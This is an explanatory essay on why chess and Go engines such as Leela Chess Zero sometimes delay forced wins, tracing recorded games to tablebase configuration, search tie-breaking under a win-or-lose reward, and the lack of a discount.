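# Do game engines toy with beaten opponents? How win-delaying play is read and what explains it

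## How an engine scores a won position, and four ways to read a delayed win

A chess or Go engine is a program that chooses moves, and the strongest engines have long outplayed every human. Yet some are strangely slow to finish a game they have already won. In August 2018 the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero could have forced checkmate within 20 moves against another engine, Chiron. According to The Wire's *the chess player that mocked her opponent*, it gave up its queen twice, promoted a pawn to a piece weaker than a queen, and gave away a rook and a knight before delivering mate. In *The Day Leela Changed Computer Chess*, Daniel Rensch asked, as many spectators did, whether an artificial intelligence can "learn to troll".

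Win-delaying play is the neutral name for moves that keep a won position won but put off the end of the game. A position is won if the player can force victory against any defence, so a move that gives up the forced win is a blunder and doesn't count. Some chess engines move their pieces back and forth, which Leela Chess Zero's developers call "shuffling" in *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020). Others give away material or promote pawns to knights. In Go, where a win by half a point is as good as a win by fifty, the equivalent is the slack move, which gives up points but not the win.

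People who say an engine is trolling are making a claim about what happens inside it. We can inspect much of that, because an engine picks its moves by computing numbers.

### From a position to a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, without human games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is a volunteer project that reproduces AlphaZero for chess.

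At the centre of AlphaZero sits a neural network f. It takes in a position s and puts out two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

The number v is the value, an estimate between −1 and +1 of how the game will end. Write z for the actual result, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Then v approximates the average of z over games that continue from s. A value of 0.9 is therefore a little ambiguous. It could stand for nine wins and a draw in ten games, or for nineteen wins and a loss in twenty. (Leela's developers later added an output that gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately.)

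The other output, p, is the policy prior, which gives the probability of each legal move before any search. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same system, likens it to a "first glance" at the board.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both outputs to choose a move. It runs many short simulations of how the game might go. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the tree of possible continuations, taking the move with the highest sum of two terms, Q and U, at every step. Q is the average of the values found so far beneath that move. U is an exploration bonus, larger for moves with a high prior and smaller for moves the search has already visited often. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the average for every move along the path. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations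 per move in training. In match play, it makes the move with the most visits.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela on endings with three and four pieces. In one position with a queen on each side, moving the queen to g1 wins and moving it to a1 only draws. The network's prior is slightly higher for the wrong move, 0.1065 against 0.0974. But the value after the winning move is 0.3477, against 0.0067 after the drawing one, and within a few simulations the search ranks the winning move first. With perfect play the winning position is worth 1, about three times the network's value. The value is an estimate, and it can be far off even when it leads the search to the right move.

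### What the reward counts

AlphaZero got its priors and values from self-play, that is, from games against itself. It began with random weights and played 44 million training games of chess. Training repeatedly adjusted the network's weights, θ, to shrink this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the value towards the game's actual result. The logarithmic term pulls the prior towards π, the search's distribution of moves, so a move that the search visited heavily tends to start with a higher prior next time. The remaining term keeps the weights small. Better values and priors improve the search, which produces better games for the next round of training.

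Only z defines success here. It has three possible values and doesn't depend on the number of moves, so a checkmate scores +1 whether it comes on move 30 or move 130. There is also no discount, the usual way in reinforcement learning to make later rewards count for less. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a study of altered chess rules, says in passing that the program "is only optimised for achieving an end result".

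Game length affects the score only when a game reaches a move limit. DeepMind's team stopped any chess training game that exceeded a maximum number of moves and scored it as a draw, so a player who delayed a win for too long would lose the +1. The network also receives the total move count and a count of moves made without progress as inputs, so it has information about length even when the score does not depend on it. Leela's developers eventually added the moves-left head, an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last.

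### The other family of engines

AlphaZero and Leela belong to the family of engines that combine a network with MCTS. An older family, whose best-known member is Stockfish, uses alpha-beta search. An alpha-beta engine looks ahead through the tree and scores a position by the line in which each side always plays its best move, a rule called minimax. Alpha-beta is a shortcut that drops a branch as soon as the engine can prove that another line is at least as good.

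MCTS averages the evaluations of positions below a move, so errors tend to cancel, as Silver and colleagues point out, whereas minimax can carry the single largest error up to the root. In the 2017 tests, Stockfish, which used minimax, examined 70 million chess positions a second, while AlphaZero, which used MCTS, examined 80 thousand.

At that time Stockfish evaluated positions using handcrafted features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety, each with a tuned weight. Many outdated accounts still describe it this way, but version 16.1 removed the handcrafted evaluation and evaluated positions only with neural networks. For version 19, released in 2026, the Stockfish team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. The engine families now overlap in how they evaluate positions and differ most clearly in how they search.

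Their scores are still not interchangeable, so a reader who sees "+1" in game commentary needs to know which engine produced it. Since version 15.1, a score of +1 from Stockfish has meant a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. On AlphaZero's scale, +1 is the maximum and means a certain win.

Some evidence suggests that the families finish games at different speeds. *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* covers a match in which Stockfish and Leela played each opening twice, once with each colour. In seven of these pairs, White won both games. Stockfish's wins in those pairs took 62 moves on average, and Leela's took 134. This large gap is not a pure measure of delay, because Stockfish was defending in all the long games and a stubborn defence also lengthens a game.

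### Solved endings, the fifty-move rule and underpromotion

When few pieces remain, an endgame tablebase can replace the engine's estimate. A tablebase is a database of positions that programmers have solved by working backwards from the end of the game. Tablebases now cover endings with up to seven pieces, including kings, and give the result under perfect play. Some also store a distance. Depth to mate, the measure Haque and colleagues use, is the number of single moves left until checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. Other tables store the distance to the next capture or pawn move, and some store only whether the position is won, drawn or lost.

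A researcher can use a tablebase to distinguish a slow win from a bad move. Haque and colleagues count a move as a mistake only if it changes the result, so by their standard an engine can go a hundred moves without making progress and still play perfectly. They do not settle how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. AlphaZero's version of the rules made the draw automatic. The rule limits shuffling, but only loosely, because any capture or pawn move resets the count.

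A pawn that reaches the far side of the board must become another piece, and players nearly always choose a queen because it is the strongest. Promoting to a rook, bishop or knight is called underpromotion. It can be the best move, because a knight can give a check that a queen cannot, and promoting to a queen sometimes causes stalemate, a draw in which the opponent is not in check but has no legal move. Players also underpromote as a joke. *The 5 Strangest Underpromotions In Chess* describes how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura did this in revenge against an engine that did not resign. AlphaZero's network encodes underpromotions alongside its other moves, using nine of its 73 layers of chess moves for them.

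### Four readings

The spectators' reading is that the engine is toying with its opponent, delaying the win because it enjoys the play or wants the opponent to suffer. The Wire asked whether the audience had watched an AI "engaging in ridicule", but also whether observers were anthropomorphising.

According to the indifference explanation, the engine scores many winning moves as equal, so it chooses among them on some basis other than speed. A chess-engine author who posts as cosmobobak similarly describes one meaning of "optimal chess" as never making a move that worsens the theoretical result and choosing arbitrarily among the rest. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) gives the indifference explanation for AlphaZero's play in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. In one nearly finished game, every available move had a value above 0.99. Having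 many moves at or near the highest possible value is called saturation.

Under the uncertainty explanation, the engine prefers moves it rates as surer wins, or it misjudges how decisive its advantage is. In *Theory*, the Chess.com user SmurfOnSteroids gave an everyday version of this explanation for the Chiron game, saying that trading off the last pieces and promoting to a rook lowers the risk of an accidental stalemate, and that they do the same in fast games.

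A delayed win can also be read as a fault, meaning a bug or a bad configuration. Another user replied to that post that the behaviour was "a bug at best" and blamed incorrectly connected tablebases. *Leela endgame training?*, a post on the TalkChess forum, raises a similar suspicion after Leela played a simple winning queen ending with no visible plan, despite having tablebases to consult. None of these forum posts reports a test, so they show little beyond what people have proposed.

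A real case can fit more than one category. The Wire reports that Leela's programmers said the engine had access only to the tables that mark a position as won, lost or drawn, not to the ones that show how to win. That might be a configuration fault, but if this is what happened, it would also cause indifference, because winning moves would look alike to the engine. Indifference can also occur in an engine that works exactly as designed, with no fault to repair, so the useful distinction is whether the program departs from what its makers intended.

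Indifference and uncertainty show up differently in an engine's scores. An indifferent engine scores the quick win and the slow win the same, so its scores give it no reason to choose between them. Uncertainty is the better description if the slow move scores clearly higher, or if the engine rates a won position as far from won.

### An aim, or a feeling

People who say an engine toys with its opponent are usually making two claims. The first is that the engine has an aim beyond winning, such as prolonging the game or humiliating its opponent. The second is that it feels something, most often enjoyment.

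An aim beyond winning is easy to separate from enjoyment. If a programmer adds a small bonus to an engine's score for every extra move, the engine has an aim beyond winning, at least in the functional sense that it selects moves for their effect on the length of the game. Hardly anyone would conclude that it was having fun. A creature could also enjoy a long win without ever choosing a move to prolong it. Nakamura presumably had both the aim and the enjoyment when he teased his engine. Humans normally have both, which may be why the two claims are often made together. An aim to humiliate doesn't even require an opponent that can be humiliated, and Chiron is also a program.

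Evidence about an engine's aims includes the reward used in training, the values the engine gave to the moves it passed over, and how its delays change when a programmer alters it or when delaying starts to risk the win. An engine that aims at a longer game should pick slow wins over equally safe quick ones more often than an arbitrary choice would.

Whether an engine feels anything is harder to determine. A record of moves cannot settle the question, because an engine with the same aim but no experience would make the same moves. Evidence would have to come from comparing how a game engine works with an account of what makes any system able to feel. Showing that an engine has no aim beyond winning would not strictly prove that it feels nothing, but its delayed wins would no longer be a reason to think that it does.

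## Recorded games in which an engine put off a win

### COKO III against Genie

Engines put off wins long before anyone trained them by self-play. In 1971 a chess program called COKO III played another, Genie, in Chicago at the second North American championship for chess programs. Dennis Cooper and Ed Kozdrowicki had written COKO by hand, in about 12,000 lines of Fortran. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Coko*, COKO offered Genie a pawn whose capture would allow a forced mate 17 plies deep (a ply is one move by one side). Genie took the pawn, mate was announced, and the game followed the predicted line for a while.

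By move 38 COKO, playing White, had a queen, a rook, a bishop and five pawns. Genie had five pawns and a king on a2 with no legal move. COKO could mate at once by moving its queen to b2 or its bishop to c4. Instead it moved its king from c2 to c1, moved it back on the next turn, and kept alternating through move 44. Queen to b2 was mate on all seven turns.

Genie used the delay to run a pawn down the board. The pawn captured another pawn and then a rook, and became a queen, which took White's bishop with check. COKO's delay was a blunder, because after that it no longer had a mate in one, and it went on to lose.

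There are two published explanations. The wiki attributes the king moves to an apparent bug and gives no detail. In *Even Computers Learnt from Morphy*, a chess forum post, greenpawn34 says the programmers had given mate a fixed numerical value, so COKO, which had two mates with the same value, played neither while both were available.

A tie between two mates doesn't explain why COKO played a third move. The explanation works better if COKO gave every forced mate the same score, however far off. After the king went to c1, Genie could move only its pawns, and no pawn move prevented mate on the following turn. The king move was therefore also a forced win, and would have scored as high as mate. Greenpawn34's idea that COKO would mate once only one mating move remained was never tested in the game, because Genie's new queen gave check when it took the bishop, and COKO had to deal with that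 first.

The post cites no source for any of this. Cooper and Kozdrowicki published papers on COKO in 1973 and 1974. Both abstracts discuss a "tree searching catastrophe", which the later one describes as a problem of selective search, where a program examines only some of the possible moves. The later abstract also says that COKO mixed brilliant solutions to chess puzzles with "unimaginable blunders". Neither abstract mentions the Genie game or how the program scored mates. The equal-score story is a plausible reconstruction, and it is compatible with the wiki's version, since most programmers would call a scoring rule that loses games this way a bug.

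Whatever the exact cause, COKO could not have learned in training to prefer long wins, because its programmers wrote its chess knowledge into the program. Uncertainty about the result is also an unlikely explanation, since the program had already found the mate.

### Leela against Chiron

Nobody seems to have accused COKO of mockery, perhaps because it lost the game, which greenpawn34 calls a horror story that computers tell each other. Leela won its game against Chiron in August 2018, and people started talking about trolling almost immediately.

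Rensch took the game from preliminary tests for a Chess.com engine championship, and The Wire dates it to 23 August. According to SmurfOnSteroids, Leela promoted one pawn to a rook, then another to a knight, and finally a third to a queen, with which it gave mate. The promoted rook and knight may be the ones The Wire lists among the pieces Leela gave away.

LCZero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018), a post that Leela's developers published the same month, describes a likely cause. Version 0.17.0 of the engine had only the tables that mark a position as won, drawn or lost, and it could use them only for positions that came directly after a capture or a pawn move. In all other positions it relied on its own network and search.

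LCZero gives the example of a position with seven pieces on the board, where Leela has a large advantage and estimates its chance of winning at 99%. If Leela gives away a piece, the opponent's capture leaves six pieces, and the table marks the new position as won. That scores 100%, so Leela chooses to give the piece away. On the next move the table no longer helps, and Leela has to win a harder ending by itself.

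This would explain the queen sacrifices, because letting the opponent capture a queen is a quick way to reach a position that the table marks as won. It would also explain the odd promotions. A promotion is a pawn move, so the table applies, and if the position is won with either a rook or a queen, both get the same score. The developers' account therefore combines two of the explanations from the previous section. Uncertainty would explain the sacrifices, because Leela rates a 100% chance of winning above a 99% chance, and indifference would explain the promotions.

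The post describes the general problem without naming the Chiron game, but it discusses the Chess.com test then in progress. The Wire attributes much the same explanation to Leela's programmers, who thought the engine was probably heading for tablebase positions that it had not yet learned to play well. The tablebases are therefore the best-supported explanation for the game, though nobody appears to have replayed it with them switched off.

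LCZero writes that it was "not rare" for Leela to draw or lose games by putting off wins, when it would have done better without tablebases. An engine that was only amusing itself in safe positions would probably not throw away results. The developers knew about the limitation when they released the version. They had written but not yet tested the code for the tables that show how to finish an ending. They considered asking Chess.com to switch off Leela's tablebases for the season, but thought they probably wouldn't.

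SmurfOnSteroids, who had pointed to the risk of accidental stalemate, also thought Leela was conserving "brain power" by not calculating how to avoid it. This doesn't fit Leela well, because the search rule described in the previous section has no term for effort, and mating in 20 moves would have taken less computation than playing on. The stalemate explanation is more plausible. If Leela had drawn many won games in training by accidental stalemate, its network might rate a rook as the safer piece. SmurfOnSteroids offers this as an educated guess, without training data to support it.

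The effort theory was meant to correct the claim that the engine was trolling, but it still gives the engine a human motive, the wish to save effort. Another user complained that SmurfOnSteroids was anthropomorphising the program "to a hilarious degree".

### Two games from 2019

If missing tables fully explained the behaviour, it should have faded once Leela could read all of them. Complaints continued into 2019, although the posted games do not always show which tables the engine had.

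In February 2019 Leela played Black against an engine called Fire in another Chess.com championship. By move 121 Fire had only its king left, while Leela still had a queen, a bishop and a pawn. A king and queen alone can force mate against a bare king in at most ten moves, and Leela took 53.

Leela promoted its pawn to a second queen at move 141 and gave one queen away at move 143. Later it let the enemy king take its bishop. Leela's king stood on c4 from move 114 until move 168, although a lone queen can't give mate without its king's help. Once the king moved, mate followed within six moves. One spectator pointed to a mate in three that Leela had not played, and complained that Leela was torturing the audience.

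The Fire game looks a little like the Chiron game, because Leela finished efficiently only after giving up nearly everything it could spare. That would fit either an engine that plays the simplest ending well and more complex ones badly, or a player who had finally grown bored of the game. The moves alone can't show which explanation is right.

In the other 2019 game, Tanseco (2019) ran one Leela network against another on his own computer, with two minutes each for the game and two extra seconds per move. He gave it as an example on 27 August in *Lc0 Weird Endgame Play When Ahead in Material*, where he wrote that Leela gave up pieces when it was ahead and won in the style of "a drunkard". He asked whether this was a bug or a mistake in his configuration.

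After White's 62nd move, Black had a king and four pawns against White's queen, rook and four pawns. White moved its rook around for four moves, then advanced a pawn and promoted it to a knight at move 74. White made 56 more moves before the game ended, and the knight made 50 of them. It wandered around the left side of the board and returned to its promotion square three times. The queen did not move again after move 62, nor the rook after move 67. At move 96 White promoted another pawn to a knight, which never moved.

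The game stops after move 130 with a win for White but no checkmate, so either Tanseco or his software must have ended it. White did not come close to a draw under the fifty-move rule, because pawn moves kept resetting the count. After the first promotion, the longest stretch without a reset was 24 moves by each side.

Tanseco's complaint about giving up pieces doesn't describe this part of the game, as White lost nothing after move 62. The only free piece came from Black, the losing side. When White captured Black's queen at move 61, Black moved its rook to a square where White's queen could take it, and White took it. A losing engine giving away a rook is hard to explain as mockery. An engine has little basis for choosing between moves when it scores them all as hopeless, and the same is true when it scores them all as won.

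Leela's delays are also hard to read as toying here because no human was playing. Both sides ran the same version of the program with different networks, so Leela would have been humiliating a close copy of itself. It could still have aimed to prolong the game, since that aim doesn't require a victim. But the game shows that Leela's delays didn't depend on a human or even an unfamiliar opponent.

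The fast time control may have made things worse. With only about two seconds per move late in the game, and apparently no graphics card to run the network quickly, the search had little chance to correct the network's first preferences. Tanseco's record contains no evaluations, so it doesn't show how White scored the knight moves compared with a quick mate. Another user replied to his post that the play was typical of Leela.

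### The June 2020 game and Stockfish's replay

None of these games includes a direct comparison with a faster player. A chess programmer made such a comparison in June 2020, after his copy of Leela beat Stockfish 11. He admired the first 30 moves, but at move 31 Leela passed over a strong queen check on c3 and, by his account, trolled for more than 180 moves before giving mate. When he had Stockfish play on from the same position, starting with the queen check, White mated at move 52, after 22 moves.

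The comparison is rough, since Stockfish played both sides of the replay and Black may have defended differently in the original game. Stockfish also didn't report a forced mate until about move 42, so at move 31 it was relying on its general evaluation of the position. Even so, the difference between 22 moves and more than 180 is too large for a better defence alone to explain.

In the evaluations posted with the game, Leela scored its own position at +28.04 on move 27 and +35.95 on move 28. By move 30 its score had dropped to +18.26, while Stockfish's was about 10.6 in Leela's favour. The scales differ, but both engines rated White's position as overwhelming, so a close evaluation does not explain Leela's delay. Leela could still have rated some moves as very slightly safer than others, and a difference that small is enough to determine which move an engine plays.

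The people who replied disagreed about whether anything needed fixing. One argued that Leela had done nothing wrong, since a faster win earns no extra points, and that anyone bored by the last hundred moves should award the game early. Another thought that the engine was not searching deeply enough. A third worried that playing a hundred pointless moves would occasionally lead to a position where an alpha-beta engine finds a draw. He gave no example, but his worry matches what LCZero had reported two years earlier about Leela's partial use of tablebases.

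One person who replied to Brausch (2020), *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, recalled that a version of the engine Komodo that used MCTS also "trolls the endgames", and said Komodo's developers had blamed the combination of MCTS and tablebases. This is second-hand, but if true, it would be evidence against a cause peculiar to Leela's training. Another user in the thread said that finding any winning line is a different task from finding the shortest one, and that a program with little time on its clock can win just as well with a mate in 30 as with a mate in 10.

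### Giving up queens without wasting time

A later game shows why giving away material should be distinguished from delaying a win, though spectators often treat the first as proof of the second. Jerry's *Leela Chess Zero traps Stockfish with BLACK* presents Leela's win over Stockfish in the 21st Chess.com championship as a lesson in patient play. Leela laid a trap for a rook at move 25 and won the rook 68 moves later. A commenter on the post was more interested in the ending, and joked about Leela's "sense of humor" in sacrificing three queens before giving mate.

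The moves mostly fit the joke. At move 102 Leela promoted a pawn to a queen, and Stockfish's rook captured it. Leela promoted another pawn on its next move and lost that queen to the same rook. While the rook was making these captures, Leela's remaining queen took Stockfish's last pawn. At move 110 this queen took the rook, and Stockfish's king recaptured. Leela immediately promoted its last pawn with check, and mated at move 115.

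The sequence took 14 moves. Leela didn't need the first two queens it lost, since they had been pawns a moment earlier, and it traded the third for White's only remaining piece. A quicker mate may well have existed. Still, this is closer to simplifying the position than to the 50 knight moves of the 2019 game, though a count of lost queens would rank it among the worst cases of toying.

The length of a win is also a poor measure of delay. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes a seven-piece ending in which the winning side needs 656 half-moves just to arrange a successful pawn advance. The fifty-move rule would make that ending a draw in a normal game, but a very long win can still be the shortest one available. To call a win delayed, a researcher needs to know how quickly the engine could have won, from a tablebase, a proven mate or at least a second engine. In the COKO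 game, the engine had a proven mate in one on seven turns in a row, and the delay is just as clear in Leela's 53 moves against Fire's bare king. Stockfish's replay is the only comparison for the June 2020 game, and most forum complaints include none.

### How the odd games come to light

These games reached the public because somebody found them strange. Rensch was watching human grandmasters at the Sinquefield Cup when a colleague who followed engines closely told him to look at the Chiron game. Tanseco posted his game because he suspected a fault. People don't usually post on forums about an engine winning a won ending in the normal way.

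People do share Leela's good games, but usually for the attack before the ending. On 30 May 2020, nine days before the Stockfish replay, the same programmer posted a Leela win over Komodo 11 in the *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* thread. He admired a bishop sacrifice at move 18. Komodo resigned at move 55, when White had a queen and two pawns against a rook, a knight and a pawn. When a game ends in a resignation like this one, the record doesn't show whether the winner would have finished cleanly or slowly.

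Tournament rules also affect how much delay spectators see. Organisers often stop a game once both engines evaluate one side as winning, which saves electricity but removes the moves in which delay would show. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), one of the main engine competitions, dropped its rule for awarding wins early in its twentieth season, which began in November 2020. According to *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*, decisive games then continued until mate or until six pieces remained. This still leaves out simple endings like the one in which Leela gave away a queen to Fire. In Chess.com's thirteenth championship, the engines played on until mate unless the game was a draw or the organisers ended it, according to *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. A spectator who watched Leela only in the Chess.com event would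 have seen more slow finishes than one who watched it only in TCEC before the rule change, even if Leela played identically in both.

So we can't tell from the shared games how often Leela delays a win. The user who called it typical may have been right. Leela's longer wins in the seventeenth Top Chess Engine Championship final also suggest this, though Stockfish's stubborn defence may account for part of the difference. A researcher could make a fair estimate by taking every game from a long match, marking the move at which each became a certain win, and having several engines finish all of them from there against the same defender.

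That would measure how often this happens but wouldn't explain why. The most useful missing figures in these cases are Leela's scores at move 31 of the June 2020 game for the queen check it rejected and the move it played instead. Comparing them would help distinguish indifference from uncertainty. The programmer replaced Leela's continuation with Stockfish's when he posted the game, so the record contains neither score.

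## What a win-or-lose reward leaves undecided

In the June 2020 game, Leela played another move instead of a queen check. If both moves won by force, an engine with AlphaZero's reward and perfectly accurate values would have scored them the same. The indifference explanation depends on this tie, which comes from how a reward for winning passes back from checkmate to earlier positions.

### Mate in 3 and mate in 20

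Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, set out the calculation with the Bellman equation, a standard tool for working out decisions one step at a time. For a player facing the best defence, it reduces to

Q(s, a) = u(s, a) + V(s′)

Here Q is the value of playing move a in position s, and u is the move's immediate reward, if any. The position after the opponent's best reply is s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best move available there. A checkmating move earns 1 and ends the game, while other moves in a won position earn nothing.

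A mating move is worth 1. A move that forces mate on the next turn earns nothing now but leads to a position worth 1, so it is worth 1 too. The same reasoning extends to longer forced mates, so a mate in 3 and a mate in 20 both have a value of exactly 1, and a player who goes for either is playing optimally.

The commentary in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* has an example from a chess variant in which stalemate counts as a win. White was clearly winning and had a "good and tempting" rook check, but AlphaZero chose a slower approach that led to the same result. It had roughly a minute per move in that game, so time pressure probably doesn't explain the choice.

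Moves that lead to a draw also earn the same reward as each other. In an example from *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), AlphaZero forces a draw for Black with a pawn move. A grandmaster said this was, in practice, the worst of the many drawing moves. Black could have played on at no risk and hoped for a mistake, but AlphaZero's training did not favor that over forcing the draw.

The grandmaster's plan to keep the defender under pressure is much closer to toying than AlphaZero's choice. AlphaZero ended the game when it could have prolonged its opponent's difficulties without risking the win. This is only one position, but we wouldn't expect that choice from an engine that enjoyed toying with its opponents.

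### The price of a discount

A discount factor γ would break the tie by multiplying the reward by a number slightly below 1 for every move it takes to arrive. With γ = 0.99, a certain mate in 3 is worth 0.99³, or about 0.970, and a certain mate in 20 is worth about 0.818, so an engine maximizing the discounted reward would choose the faster mate.

It also has a reason to take risks. Suppose a sharp line wins in 3 moves 97% of the time, a careful line wins in 20 moves 99% of the time, and all the other games are draws.

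| Line | No discount | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% win in 3 moves | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.967 |
| 99% win in 20 moves | 0.990 | 0.810 | 0.970 |

With γ = 0.99, the sharp line has a much higher value even though it wins less often. Its value would still be higher if its chance of winning were only 84%. In a tournament that awards one point for a win of any length, this engine would give up points to win sooner.

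A poster in the TalkChess thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* imagined a version of chess that awards 1 point for a win in 100 moves, 1.1 for a win in 90 and 1.2 for a win in 80. The poster is right that Leela would learn to mate earlier under these rules, but it would also learn to prefer an 84% chance of winning in 80 moves to a certain win in 100.

With a weaker discount of 0.999, the careful line is slightly ahead again, and two certain wins still get different values, 0.997 and 0.980. But a gap this small may not change which move the search plays.

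Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, tried to avoid choosing a discount by hand. They rank all outcomes, with quick wins above slow ones, and a player's reward is the fraction of recent training games that ended worse for its side. Nobody has to decide how many moves a percentage point of winning chances is worth. But the engine still maximises an average of these rewards, so it can accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for a quicker win, and how much lower depends on how its recent games went.

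### How the search breaks a tie

Without a discount, something else has to pick the move. Each AlphaZero simulation follows the move with the highest Q + U, which written out is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

P is the move's prior, n is the number of visits to that move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position. c controls how much the search explores. In AlphaZero, c grows slowly with N but is the same for every move in a position.

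Suppose every move in a position wins and has the same Q. Q, c and √N then don't affect the comparison, so the search always goes to the move with the largest P / (1 + n). Each visit to a move lowers its ratio, so the ratios stay roughly equal and the visits end up in proportion to the priors. If a shuffling move has a prior of 0.60 and a mating move has one of 0.05, then over 800 simulations the shuffle gets about 480 visits and the mate about 40. The engine plays the most visited move, so it shuffles. With 80,000 simulations, the shuffle would get 48,000 visits and the mate 4,000, so the engine would still shuffle.

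Training doesn't fix this by itself. In self-play, AlphaZero picks moves in proportion to their visits, so it would mate on about one turn in 20. It then adjusts the prior towards the visit shares, but these are 0.60 and 0.05, the same as the prior, so the prior doesn't change. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the priors during training, as Silver and colleagues describe, but this spreads visits more evenly among the winning moves without favouring the mate.

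Exact ties are probably rare, because Q is an average of network estimates, but a near-tie can also leave the shuffle with more visits than the mate. If c = 1 and every move except the mate has a Q slightly below 1, the mate overtakes the shuffle after 800 simulations only if its lead in Q is about 0.05 or more. With a lead of 0.01, the mate gets about 54 visits and the shuffle about 470. These figures give only an idea of the scale, because they treat each Q as fixed, which a real search doesn't. The lead that the mate needs shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so in a search 100 times longer it would need a lead of about 0.005.

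This is why a weak discount may do so little. With γ = 0.99, wasting a single move lowers the return by only 0.01 if the engine mates straight afterwards, which is too little for 800 simulations to overturn a strong prior for shuffling. A discount works better once training games contain long delays, because those games lower the network's value for positions where it tends to shuffle.

When only one move wins, the prior matters much less. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a chess position with a forced mate in two, where Leela's network gave a prior of about 61% to one move and 16% to another. After 15 nodes of search, the first move had an estimated winning chance of 48.5% and the second had 100%. Leela found the win in less than a millisecond. If both moves won, a prior like this could decide how long the game lasts.

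*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* provides the best experimental evidence, from the game Hex. In one position, Black could win at once by playing on one cell or a turn later by playing on another. The researchers ran AlphaZero's search 100 times, and in most runs it gave the slower move a higher probability. In a nearly finished game with values close to the maximum, Black had six moves that brought the win closer but sometimes played a seventh that achieved nothing. Black took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations.

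The researchers then tested the agent in positions where it would lose unless it completed its connection immediately. By the end of training, it could use all the patterns they tested to win such games. It passed these tests less often when they removed the threat, which they attribute to its taking a longer route to victory. They did not vary the priors, so the experiment is more direct evidence that the moves' values were nearly tied than that the prior broke the tie.

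### Proving a win

When an AlphaZero simulation reaches checkmate, the result is exact, but the search only adds it to an average. Programmers can let the search prove results instead. A position is a proven win if some move gives mate, or if some move leads to a proven win against every possible reply. The program passes these proofs back up the tree, and can play a proven winning move even if the search has rarely visited it.

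In the example with 800 simulations, the search would try the mating move within about the first 20. A program that acted on proofs could stop there and mate. Under the visit rule, even a proven win takes time to affect which move the program plays. Haque and colleagues describe a pawn ending in which Leela preferred a drawing king move until its search was deep enough to confirm that a pawn advance won. The value of the advance jumped at about 2,200 simulations, but Leela did not play it until about 2,700.

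Proofs only help with wins that the search can reach. Maharaj and colleagues report that Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate in a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous study with a forced mate in 15. Leela found the mate only after they played the first move for it, and even then it needed another 5.5 million positions. In a long ending with no mate nearby, an engine may have no move that is proven to win.

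A proof can also recreate the tie if the program records only that a move wins. It then rates a proven mate in 1 and a proven mate in 2 equally, which is the fault greenpawn34's account implies for COKO III. To break the tie, the program must also store the number of moves to mate. We might then expect it to play aimlessly for a long stretch and finish cleanly as soon as mate comes within reach. Leela's game against Fire follows this pattern, though the moves alone don't show that proofs were responsible.

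### A win that is always available

If we ignore the drawing rules for now, a player could reach a position where they can either mate or make a waiting move that leads back to the same choice. Mating is worth 1. Waiting earns nothing immediately but leads back to a position worth 1, so it is also worth 1. A player who always chooses a move of maximal value can therefore wait on every turn and never win, even though each choice is optimal.

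Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994) covers the general case of this procrastination problem in its treatment of undiscounted rewards. In what Puterman calls positive models, where no reward is negative, choosing an action of maximal value at every step does not guarantee the best total. The value the player has yet to collect must also shrink towards zero as play continues, and for the player who waits forever it stays at 1.

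The guarantee holds in Puterman's negative models, where every reward is zero or negative. Won endings would be negative models if each move had a reward of −1. Mating now would then total −1 and waiting one move before mating would total −2, so the two choices would no longer tie.

A trained engine differs from the imaginary player because its network learns the average result of its own games rather than the result of perfect play. If AlphaZero waited forever in self-play, those games would end as draws. The network's value for the position would fall towards 0 while mate would still be worth 1, so the search would start to choose the mate. Training can therefore correct delays that turn wins into draws, but the reward doesn't penalize delays that still end in a win. For example, a player who mates on 5% of turns takes 20 turns on average, but with no deadline it always wins eventually,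 so the value stays at 1.

Schmidt and colleagues saw a trained agent procrastinate in a small game where two chess kings try to cross a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. A player wins by reaching the far side or capturing the other king. In one position, one move wins in 11 plies and another in 15. The researchers tested their agents against a perfect player and declared a draw after 180 plies. At one stage of training, an agent kept making moves that preserved the win but delayed it until the game ended in a draw.

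Agents whose reward counted only wins, draws and losses needed time to unlearn moves that led to timeouts. Even at the end of training, they failed to hold out as long as possible in lost positions. Under that reward, all moves in a lost position tie at −1, as Black's may have done in Tanseco's game. Agents whose reward fell steadily the longer a win took learned optimal play quickly.

### What a deadline changes

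The fifty-move rule in chess stops a player from delaying a win forever, but it leaves plenty of room for delay. On the last turn before the draw, mate is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. One turn earlier, waiting is still worth 1, because the player can mate on the next turn. A player that values every position correctly can therefore put off a mate in 3 until exactly three moves remain, and then has to begin.

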